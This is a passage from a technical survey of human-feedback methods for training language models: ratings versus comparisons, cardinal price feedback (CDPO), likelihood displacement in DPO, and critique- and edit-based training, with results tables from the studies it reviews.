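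| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat reward-only training on every benchmark. The gains are largest on the puzzles, where the training and test questions are of the same kind, and smaller in mathematics. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 0.058 to 0.088 is about one more correct answer. Language models also graded the writing, so those scores don't show that human readers would prefer the stories.

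Rewarding both attempts usually improves the first one very little, but on the Binary Matrix puzzles it raised first-attempt accuracy to 95%, compared with 12.5% for training on one attempt. The untrained model solved only one in a thousand of these puzzles, so reward-only training had almost no successes to learn from. Critiques may have produced the first successful revisions, and what the model learned from them may have improved its first attempts, since the same model makes both.

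Song and colleagues also tested whether the text of the critique mattered or whether a second attempt was enough. They replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well on the logic puzzles and mathematics, so the content of the critiques contributed. The model trained to predict critiques could also write its own and use them to revise its answers, which improved for a few rounds and then levelled off.

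But these critiques all came from another model, Qwen3-235B, rather than from people. It has 235 billion parameters, while the model in training, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's solutions. In one example from the shortest-path task, the critique listed every square on a correct route, and the small model only had to turn the squares into directions. None of the methods in the main comparison trained the small model directly on the larger model's solutions, so it isn't clear how much the critique format added.

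A developer training one of the strongest models may have no stronger model to write the critiques. People could write them, but they would have to keep writing throughout training, because each critique responds to an answer the model has just given. The shortest-path run lasted more than 600 training steps, with new answers at every step. Song and colleagues expect that real critiques would be noisier and more subjective, and that developers would probably have to filter them before use.

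## Labelling experiments: ratings against comparisons

A simulated evaluator's ratings and comparisons are consistent because a program computes both from the same reward. People's ratings and comparisons may not be. The shop owner might give two pieces of advice 5 out of 7 each and still prefer one of them. She might even rate one piece lower than another, then prefer it when she sees them side by side.

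Most researchers expect comparisons to be a better format than ratings. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual case. Ratings bunch up at the top of the scale, so they can't separate the best items, and different people use the scale differently. Comparisons are less prone to both problems, and having to choose may make people think harder. But comparing takes more effort, because the evaluator has to keep two long answers in mind at once. Fageot and colleagues know of only one paper that argues for ratings, but an early experiment with translations also favoured ratings.

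### The same translations in both formats

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. A group of 14 chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference.

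The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for comparisons, so neither format was clearly more reliable. To remove the difference between strict and generous students, the researchers then standardised the ratings by subtracting each student's average score and dividing by the spread of that student's scores, which raised alpha for ratings to 0.282. Students who judged the same items twice were more consistent with comparisons (0.509 against 0.401), but the difference was not statistically significant.

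Ratings were also easier to learn from. A reward model trained on them had a correlation of 0.22 with an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.13 for one trained on comparisons. Reinforcement learning then raised the translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. The students' reliability probably doesn't explain this lead, because the gap was about as large when a program supplied the feedback, with BLEU scores of 28.2 for ratings and 27.8 for comparisons.

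A newer experiment controls better for differences between people. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each translation in all three formats. In one format, they marked the errors in a single translation, and a formula turned the marks into a score. In the other two, they saw a pair of translations and either chose the better one or marked the errors in both.

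| Format | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing a winner barely improved agreement. Marking errors with both translations in view helped more, especially for German. All three formats gave the same winner for nine of the ten pairs of translation systems, and the difference on the tenth was not significant. Choosing a winner cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, so it suits someone who only wants to know which system is better.

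Comparisons seem to help most on matters of taste. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated and compared the same paintings. They agreed with each other more when comparing, especially on subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Part of this gain may come from extra judgements, since each expert's ranking from comparisons pooled many choices, while the ranking from ratings used single scores from 1 to 5. The comparisons also gave no common scale across categories, so they couldn't show whether a painting in one category was better than one in another.

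### Where the 60% disagreement comes from

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. They collected judgements on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' judgements for each item and turned the ratings into comparisons. For example, ratings of 5 and 4 became a win for the answer rated 5, and two 5s became a tie.

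| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings have a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Only the first two rows count as agreement, and they add up to 40.6% of pairs. About three-quarters of the disagreement comes from pairs where one format gave a tie and the other didn't. Ties are common in ratings because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, where only three scores are available. Someone who rates two answers 6 and slightly prefers one hasn't contradicted herself. The two formats had opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, but that is a third of the pairs in which both had a winner.

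Some of these reversals would have happened without any change of format, because different people did the rating and the comparing. When Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed about 63% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). The match is rough, since only the first figure involves a single worker, but it suggests that changing the format added little disagreement beyond what came from changing the people. Ties also lower agreement within a single format. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people's comparisons agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

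Ratings and comparisons disagree much less when the same people give both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two answers and then say which was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option to call them equally good. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Among pairs with equal ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference, so comparisons captured differences that a five-point scale had missed. The correlation may overstate how well the formats agree, because annotators who had just rated one answer higher would probably feel obliged to prefer it.

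### What evaluators noticed, and which model won

To learn why the formats disagreed, Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their judgements. One prompt was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and mentioned PersonX and PersonY once each. Both answers broke these rules. The first was short, and the second was a long story about sharing an orange. Workers who saw one answer at a time checked it against the instructions and gave the first 4 out of 7 and the second 2. Two out of three workers who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

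In another case, workers who compared two decent answers noticed that one sounded unnatural, while the raters mostly explained why each answer was good. Plausibly, raters look to the instructions for a standard, while people comparing answers look for differences between them. But these are a few selected examples, and they don't support a general rule about what people notice. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when comparing. The reverse happened in the "peeling" example.

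The format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5 because they had too little human feedback. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human evaluators then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

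When evaluators made comparisons, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, answers picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When evaluators gave ratings instead, the ratings-trained model improved on ordinary answers by 5 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. The comparison-trained model therefore had a clear lead only when evaluators made comparisons, and the 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to count as a lead for the ratings-trained model.

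The reversal was much clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In a repeat with a different type of reward model, the ratings-trained version led 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 gave ratings and trailed 43.9% to 47.3% when it made comparisons. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training feedback, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's biases in one format and scored well when the same biases decided the winner. A developer who tests a model only in the format used to train it could overestimate the improvement.

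### Choosing a model with comparisons alone

Even perfectly consistent comparisons may not contain enough information to choose between models. Suppose a developer can train one of two assistants for the shop owner. Model A correctly tells her not to sell milk that was left out of the fridge overnight, but writes a dull sign for her window. Model B writes a good sign but tells her the milk is fine. Comparing their answers to each prompt gives each model one win.

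Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only data on which of two answers to the same prompt is better can return the most preferred model for every possible set of available models and every possible preference over them. This holds for datasets of any size.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Two developers agree on which answer is better for every prompt, but one cares more about the milk and prefers model A, while the other cares more about the sign and prefers model B. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

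This theorem is narrower than the claim in the paper's summary that no algorithm relying only on ordinal comparisons can reliably find the preferred model. The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer could also show the owner all four answers and ask which model she would rather have. Her reply would be ordinal, and it would identify the preferred model. This is harder in practice because real models answer a vast range of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that choosing between two chat assistants might take a labeller weeks.

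The theorem also matters only if the developer must make a trade-off. If one model could give both good answers, comparisons would be enough to find it. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that comparisons across problems aren't necessary, because a model only has to choose among answers to the problem it is given. That is right for a model flexible enough to improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during DPO training and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began. This fits their claim that training involves trade-offs, although overfitting can also make held-out examples worse.

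### Reading strength from frequency

RLHF seems to avoid the problem, because a reward model trained on comparisons does produce numbers. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap between two rewards shows that the numbers depend on how often people prefer each answer:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of evaluators who prefer $A$. If 99% prefer it, the gap is 4.6.

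Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency measures how obvious a difference is, not how much it matters. If 99% of people would prefer a sign without a spelling mistake, and 99% would prefer the correct advice about the milk, the formula gives both improvements the same value. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from other pairs.

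They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong because the strengths of people's preferences don't follow the logistic distribution it implies. This argument is weaker, because the model assumes a logistic distribution for the random error in a single comparison and makes no assumption about how strengths vary from one pair to another.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce people's choices. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the score gaps between any three answers have to add up. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and 88% must prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no scores fit all three percentages, even though the majority in each comparison still favors the order A, B, C.

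How often each pair of answers is compared can also change which answer DPO makes most likely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best answer the highest probability, 48%. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the other two answers, DPO gave the best answer the lowest probability, 21%.

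### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to have labellers put the better answer on top and then enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If the correct advice about the milk is worth \$5 more than the wrong advice and the good sign is worth \$1 more than the dull one, model A is ahead by \$4.

Money has an advantage over a rating scale because \$5 is five times as much as \$1, whereas nothing makes a 5 out of 5 worth five times a 1 out of 5. To train on the answers, the researchers replace the DPO loss with a squared error. With $m$ for the stated price and the rest as before,

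$$L_{\text{CDPO}} = \big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - m\big)^2$$

They call this cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers, with less and less force, whereas CDPO aims for a gap that matches the price. They also prove that a reward model fitted to accurate prices for every pair of answers would always identify the best available model.

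Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 judgements on answers from two public datasets. They estimated that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer per item than a plain comparison, though nobody timed them. The extra time is worthwhile if the prices measure what they are meant to.

The prices were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that real and hypothetical payments don't give very different results. Exaggeration does no harm if a labeller inflates every price by the same factor, because the researchers divide each labeller's prices by their spread. Exaggeration would distort training if labellers inflated prices more for some kinds of improvement, such as safer advice. Labellers also priced answers to other people's questions, and a student, for example, has little reason to know what good advice on setting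 prices is worth to a shop owner.

The labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small set of shared items. They earned bonuses for agreement, which can encourage people to guess what others will say, as peer prediction can.

### Three tests of willingness to pay

The first experiment tested whether prices predict which model a person prefers overall. Labellers saw two models that differed on only three prompts, gave a comparison and a price for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each used this feedback to set only the weight of one model in a mixture of the two. Over 401 trials, CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time.

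With one number to set, DPO in effect picks the model that won more of the three prompts, while CDPO adds up the prices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, counting both as right when the labeller had no preference. So the prices contain information about importance that wins lack, but counting wins was already right in most trials. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, so other designs might show a smaller gain.

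The second experiment trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated feedback, using an existing reward model's scores as the true values of the answers. DPO was given only which answer had the higher reward, while CDPO was given the exact difference. CDPO's answers earned about 50% more reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal feedback would be worth collecting even if it cost ten times as much. That goes too far, because the simulated differences had no errors, unlike the prices people give.

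The third experiment used the labellers' real prices to train the same model. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the answer that people preferred, on pairs it hadn't seen in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
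| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO does better where more is at stake and is less accurate on style. But both methods' accuracy across all pairs was close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so neither had learned much about which answers people prefer. The Arena-Hard benchmark has 500 difficult prompts, so the gap between 3.8% and 5.9% is about ten wins, and the paper gives no margin of error. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

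The results also depended heavily on the drift penalty $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred answer in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the figure was 34% for both. CDPO stayed ahead on the weighted measures throughout, but changing $\beta$ moved its accuracy on all pairs by 31 points, far more than most of the gaps between the two methods. There is therefore fairly good evidence that prices reveal importance, but weak evidence that they produce a better assistant.

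### Recording strength without a price

Developers can also ask annotators to say in words how strongly they prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on annotators' ratings and preferences for the same answers, then used RewardBench, a standard benchmark, to test how often each model picked the better of two answers.

| Training feedback | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
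| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

They weighted each comparison by the strength of the preference, multiplying the Bradley–Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This closed most of the gap with ratings. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that comparisons make better reward models. In models trained from scratch, using the strength as a margin, as Llama 2's developers did, was no better than using the winner alone.

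Numbering the labels 1, 2 and 3 assumes they are equally spaced, but nothing guarantees that "much better" is three times "slightly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this numbering by default. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats the labels as ordered categories and uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for such data. Its reward models predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from information developers already have about each response, which requires no extra work from annotators.

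Fageot and colleagues combine ratings and comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose quality the model learns along with that of the real items. In their simulations, splitting a fixed budget between the two formats could beat spending it all on one when the order of the best items mattered most and the system directed comparisons towards those items. Ratings can cover every item using little of the budget, and comparisons can then separate the items near the top.

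### When users want different things

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single set of preferences, normally the developer's. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training on comparisons serves many users well on average. They assume that each user has their own rewards, between 0 and 1, and compares answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with reliability $b$.

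Suppose that $b$ is 5 and that three-quarters of shop owners get a reward of 0.2 from short answers and 0 from long ones, while the other quarter get 1 from long answers and 0 from short ones. Short answers then win 55% of comparisons, although long answers have the higher average reward (0.25 against 0.15). The minority's strong preference counts for too little because the probability of choosing an answer can't exceed 100%, however much someone prefers it.

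Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average that a training method achieves, in the worst case. If each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

At $b=5$ this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than roughly 40% of the best average. RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees. Their distortion can grow exponentially with $b$ when training limits how far the model can drift from the original. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well as any rival model in head-to-head comparisons, comes close to the minimum distortion. These are worst cases, and typical groups of users may lose far less.

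Finer ratings can reveal differences between users that a yes or no hides. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) gives the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that might each get 60% approval, even though opinions on abortion are far more extreme. But adding up ratings, or the prices people offer, requires a common scale. A wealthy owner may offer \$20 for an improvement that matters more to a poorer owner who offers \$2. Dividing each person's prices by the spread of those prices corrects for wealth, but it also gives someone who cares little about any of the answers as much influence as someone who depends on them.

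## Labelling experiments: critiques and edits against comparisons

Someone who compares two answers can only choose between texts the model has already written, whereas a critique or an edit can lead to an answer better than both. Several research groups have tested whether this advantage holds in practice by training models on critiques or edits that people wrote.

### Marking passages for a model to rewrite

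CH-Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had GPT-4.1 write difficult questions about documents from four sources (Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia and AI research papers). One question required a staff training programme, based on a customer's review, that would balance "sass" with professionalism. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered each question twice with the document in its prompt.

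Four annotators read these pairs of answers and highlighted passages they liked or disliked. For each passage they ticked reasons from a list, such as wordiness or misrepresenting the source, and could add a comment. They then chose the better answer in each pair. The dataset has 277 annotated answers, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones.

Llama then rewrote its own answers one disliked passage at a time, so an answer with five disliked passages gives five pairs of successive versions.

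The researchers trained Llama on different selections from this data, and four people judged the resulting models on 40 new questions. The table gives Elo scores, which come from chess and are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Training data | Elo | Difference from the best model, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
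| SFT on fully rewritten answers | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Comparisons of two original answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original paired with its first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original paired with its full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | |

Training on stepwise edits beat training on comparisons by 169 points, which implies that people would prefer the edit-trained model's answer 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the edits probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The human judges made 263 choices among seven models, or about a dozen for each pair of models. When GPT-4 judged answers to 138 questions, the lead was larger, at 253 points, and the interval was narrower, though GPT-4's choices may differ from people's.

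The number of pairs explains little of the lead, since 277 stepwise edits did about as well as 1,303. Full rewrites, which a model could produce in one go, did nearly as well.

Unlike the comparison-trained model, the models trained on edits first went through SFT on the fully rewritten answers. SFT alone did not help, but it may have prepared the models for the preference training that followed. A fairer test would have used the same SFT before training on the comparisons. The experiment also lacked the control that Saunders and colleagues used, revisions made without any critique, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt.

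The annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all about which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues interpret this as people noticing different faults. That is plausible because the instructions didn't ask anyone to mark every fault, but it means agreement can't be used to check whether a particular mark was right. The researchers also leave open whether the method would help a much stronger model.

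### When both texts become less likely

Ordinary DPO could fail badly on the stepwise edits, with the model's output degenerating during training. One likely cause is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred text becomes less likely even as the loss falls. The term comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024).

This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between $\log\rho(y_w)$ and $\log\rho(y_l)$. Suppose training halves the probability of "Raise your coffee prices by 10% next month" ($y_w$) and divides the probability of "Raise all your prices by 10% next month" ($y_l$) by ten. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, even though the model is now less likely to give the better advice.

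Edits are especially prone to this because the two texts are so similar. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities, meaning the changes to the model's parameters that would make each text more likely. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the change in the preferred text's log probability is proportional to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

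If the texts have little in common, the last term is usually small and the preferred text becomes more likely. The two pieces of pricing advice share most of their words, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction and the two terms almost cancel. The result can easily be negative. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95, the result is $1 - 1.14 = -0.14$.

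Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score of the same form (with the sign reversed) that uses the model's internal representations of the two texts instead of the gradients. In the datasets they tested, pairs with high scores caused most of the displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred texts also lose probability on unseen test data.

The lost probability must go to other texts. This is harmless if they paraphrase the preferred one, but they can also mean the opposite. When Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Subtracting one negative word from another removes much of the meaning they share. More worryingly, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped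 from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Changing the loss or the data

A common remedy is the combined loss that Misra and colleagues tested with simulated users, which adds the SFT loss for the preferred text with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

This pushes the preferred text's probability up directly.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred text becomes less likely than it was before training:

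$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) - \beta\lambda\max(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w))\big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the changes to the pricing advice described above would raise this loss from 0.69 to 0.79, so training would no longer favour them.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap instead of widening it forever:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

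With $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5. The loss resembles the squared error that Whitfill and Slocum use for prices, but its target is the same for every pair. It limits how far apart the two texts move but doesn't prevent both from becoming less likely, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of data and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. For every kind of edit, that was APO-down, a loss designed to lower the probability of both texts, and the rejected text's more. Whether a falling probability is a fault therefore depends on what the model writes instead.

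Developers can also remove the pairs with the highest similarity scores from the data. When Razin and colleagues did this, it protected the model's refusals better than adding an SFT term did. This filtering suits a large set of ordinary comparisons, but it could remove much of a dataset of edits, because a small correction almost always leaves two similar texts.

### Translators' corrections

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used human edits in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. Translators routinely correct machine translations before publication, and the uncorrected version is usually discarded. Berger and colleagues kept both versions as a preference pair. Their data included 7,000 sentences translated from English into German and 9,290 into Russian, although the translators had left more than half of the Russian ones unchanged.

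They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, in several ways. The scores below, out of 100, come from XCOMET-XL, a program that rates translations. The last column shows how often the trained model gave the corrected German translation a higher probability than the uncorrected one.

| Training | German | Russian | Correction more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33 | 85.50 | 57.8% |
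| SFT | 95.63 | 95.29 | 61.7% |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 | 68.3% |
| IPO with an SFT term | 95.67 | 95.55 | 67.6% |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 | 69.9% |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 95.91 | 95.85 | 69.3% |

SFT on the corrections also made the uncorrected translations more likely, although they never appeared as targets. In Russian, their probability rose even more than that of the corrections. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly describes how a single training step on a preferred text also raised the probability of lightly reworded versions. In German, IPO alone widened the gap between the corrected and uncorrected translations but made both less likely. SFT followed by preference training made the German corrections more likely while keeping the probability of the uncorrected versions at or below its original level.

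SFT helped most in Russian because Tower-Base couldn't yet do the task and often translated the instruction instead of the sentence. Preference training changes which of two texts is more likely, but if both are very unlikely, the model will go on writing something else. SFT first made translations likely, and IPO could then favour the better ones. In German, where the model already translated well, doing SFT before IPO made no difference to the XCOMET-XL score and added 0.3 points on a larger version of the metric.

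This suggests that the missing SFT stage in CH-Wang and colleagues' comparison is a less serious problem than it seemed. Llama could already answer the questions, so SFT beforehand would probably have helped the comparison-trained model only a little. The inference is weak, because translating a sentence is very different from answering a long question.

No person judged the translations in this experiment. Berger and colleagues also used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop each training run, which could favour methods that suit that metric, though a separate metric gave a similar ranking. They didn't have translators choose between two translations, so their results can't show that models learn more from corrections than from comparisons.

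### One group to criticise, another to edit

Berger and colleagues argue that a correction is a reliable preference because the translator sets out to write something better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, found that paid annotators don't always do this. The project, run by the chip company Nvidia, recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people wrote a short critique of each answer, and the researchers kept the three critiques whose overall verdicts agreed most. Other annotators then edited the answer to follow those critiques. The researchers left out answers that most annotators found perfect, which needed no edit, or useless, which needed a complete rewrite.

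In the early rounds, many editors ignored the critiques and changed what they thought needed changing. One answer about destination weddings included a generic point about "unique experiences" that a critic called unnecessary. A good edit deleted only that point, while a bad edit also cut a point about the local economy and added advice about legal paperwork that nobody had asked for.

When the researchers examined such disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. An editor who accepts that an answer has a serious fault has to fix it, while a critic only has to point it out. Cutting text is also quicker than writing it, and bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same answers added 33.

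Wang and colleagues had people redo the bad edits, then used the old and new versions as a preference pair, with the new edit marked as better. An edit was "bad" if it departed from the critique, so a user could still prefer it. For example, a couple planning a wedding abroad might well have preferred the version with the legal advice.

The researchers trained one model to write critiques and another to edit. After SFT alone, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique named clear faults. They attribute this to human edits keeping most of the original words, which lets a model predict most of the target correctly just by copying. They trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies. The edit model stopped returning answers unchanged after they trained it with reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

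### Using critiques when the model answers

While the assistant is in use, it drafts an answer, the feedback model writes ten critiques, and the edit model revises the draft using up to three of them. The table shows results with a 70-billion-parameter assistant. AlpacaEval has easier prompts than Arena-Hard, and GPT-4 models judged the answers on both.

| System | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
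| Assistant alone | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Assistant criticises and edits its own answer | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Edit model trained without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Feedback and edit models, SFT only | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Feedback and edit models, with reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |

Comparing the two SFT-trained edit models isolates the effect of the critiques. They raised scores by about two points on the difficult prompts but lowered them by three on the easy ones, where revising without a critique worked best. The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points either way, so even the gain on difficult prompts is uncertain. A weaker assistant of the same size gained far more from the full system, rising from 62.4 to 74.8. But when the researchers reduced the feedback model, edit model and assistant to 8 billion parameters each, the assistant's score fell from 18.3 to 15.8 with the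 system.

The system improved with more computing power. When the assistant wrote 16 answers and a reward model chose the best, the Arena-Hard score was 88.5. With roughly the same amount of generated text, the score was 91.0 when the assistant wrote eight answers and each was revised using up to 16 useful critiques. The reward model also chose among these revised answers, so the critiques supplemented the reward model rather than replacing it.

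Annotators compared the scaled-up system with the plain assistant on 44 usable prompts. They preferred the scaled-up system's revised answer on 16 prompts and the plain assistant's answer on 7, and found no real difference on the other 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

SFT on the revised answers raised the assistant's score from 85.0 to 88.4, and the trained assistant needed no critiques. Revisions can therefore improve a model's first attempts, but the extra drafts and the reward model also helped produce the revised answers. *HelpSteer3* has no experiment that spends the same annotation budget on comparisons.

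### All three formats from the same annotators

Early results suggested that models could learn a lot from a few written critiques. In 2022, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* reported that after GPT-3 was trained on revisions based on only 100 critiques, people preferred its summaries to human ones 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The researchers wrote the critiques themselves, and the human summaries were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts.

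*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) repeated the experiment with hired annotators. This time, a model trained on revisions from 100 critiques did worse than the instruction-tuned model that had written the original summaries. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues suspect this was because the annotators' critiques were more varied, while the ones they had written themselves often stated what the summary should include. An experiment in which researchers write the feedback can therefore overstate the results a developer would get by hiring people.

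The larger study is unusually good for comparing formats because, for each Reddit post, one annotator compared two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal summary. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's summaries to the annotators' own, which were much better than those from Reddit. The hours are calculated from the average time per item.

| Training on 5,000 posts | Wins against human summaries | Annotator hours |
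|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 22.5% | 0 |
| SFT on that model's summaries | 27.3% | 0 |
| SFT on human summaries | 28.9% | 272 |
| SFT on revisions based on critiques | 31.3% | 253 |
| The same, with a comparison-trained reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8% | 339 |

Training on critique-based revisions did slightly better than training on human summaries, but the first four figures have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The critiques' main contribution was the four points they added over SFT on the model's own summaries, a baseline that needed no annotators.

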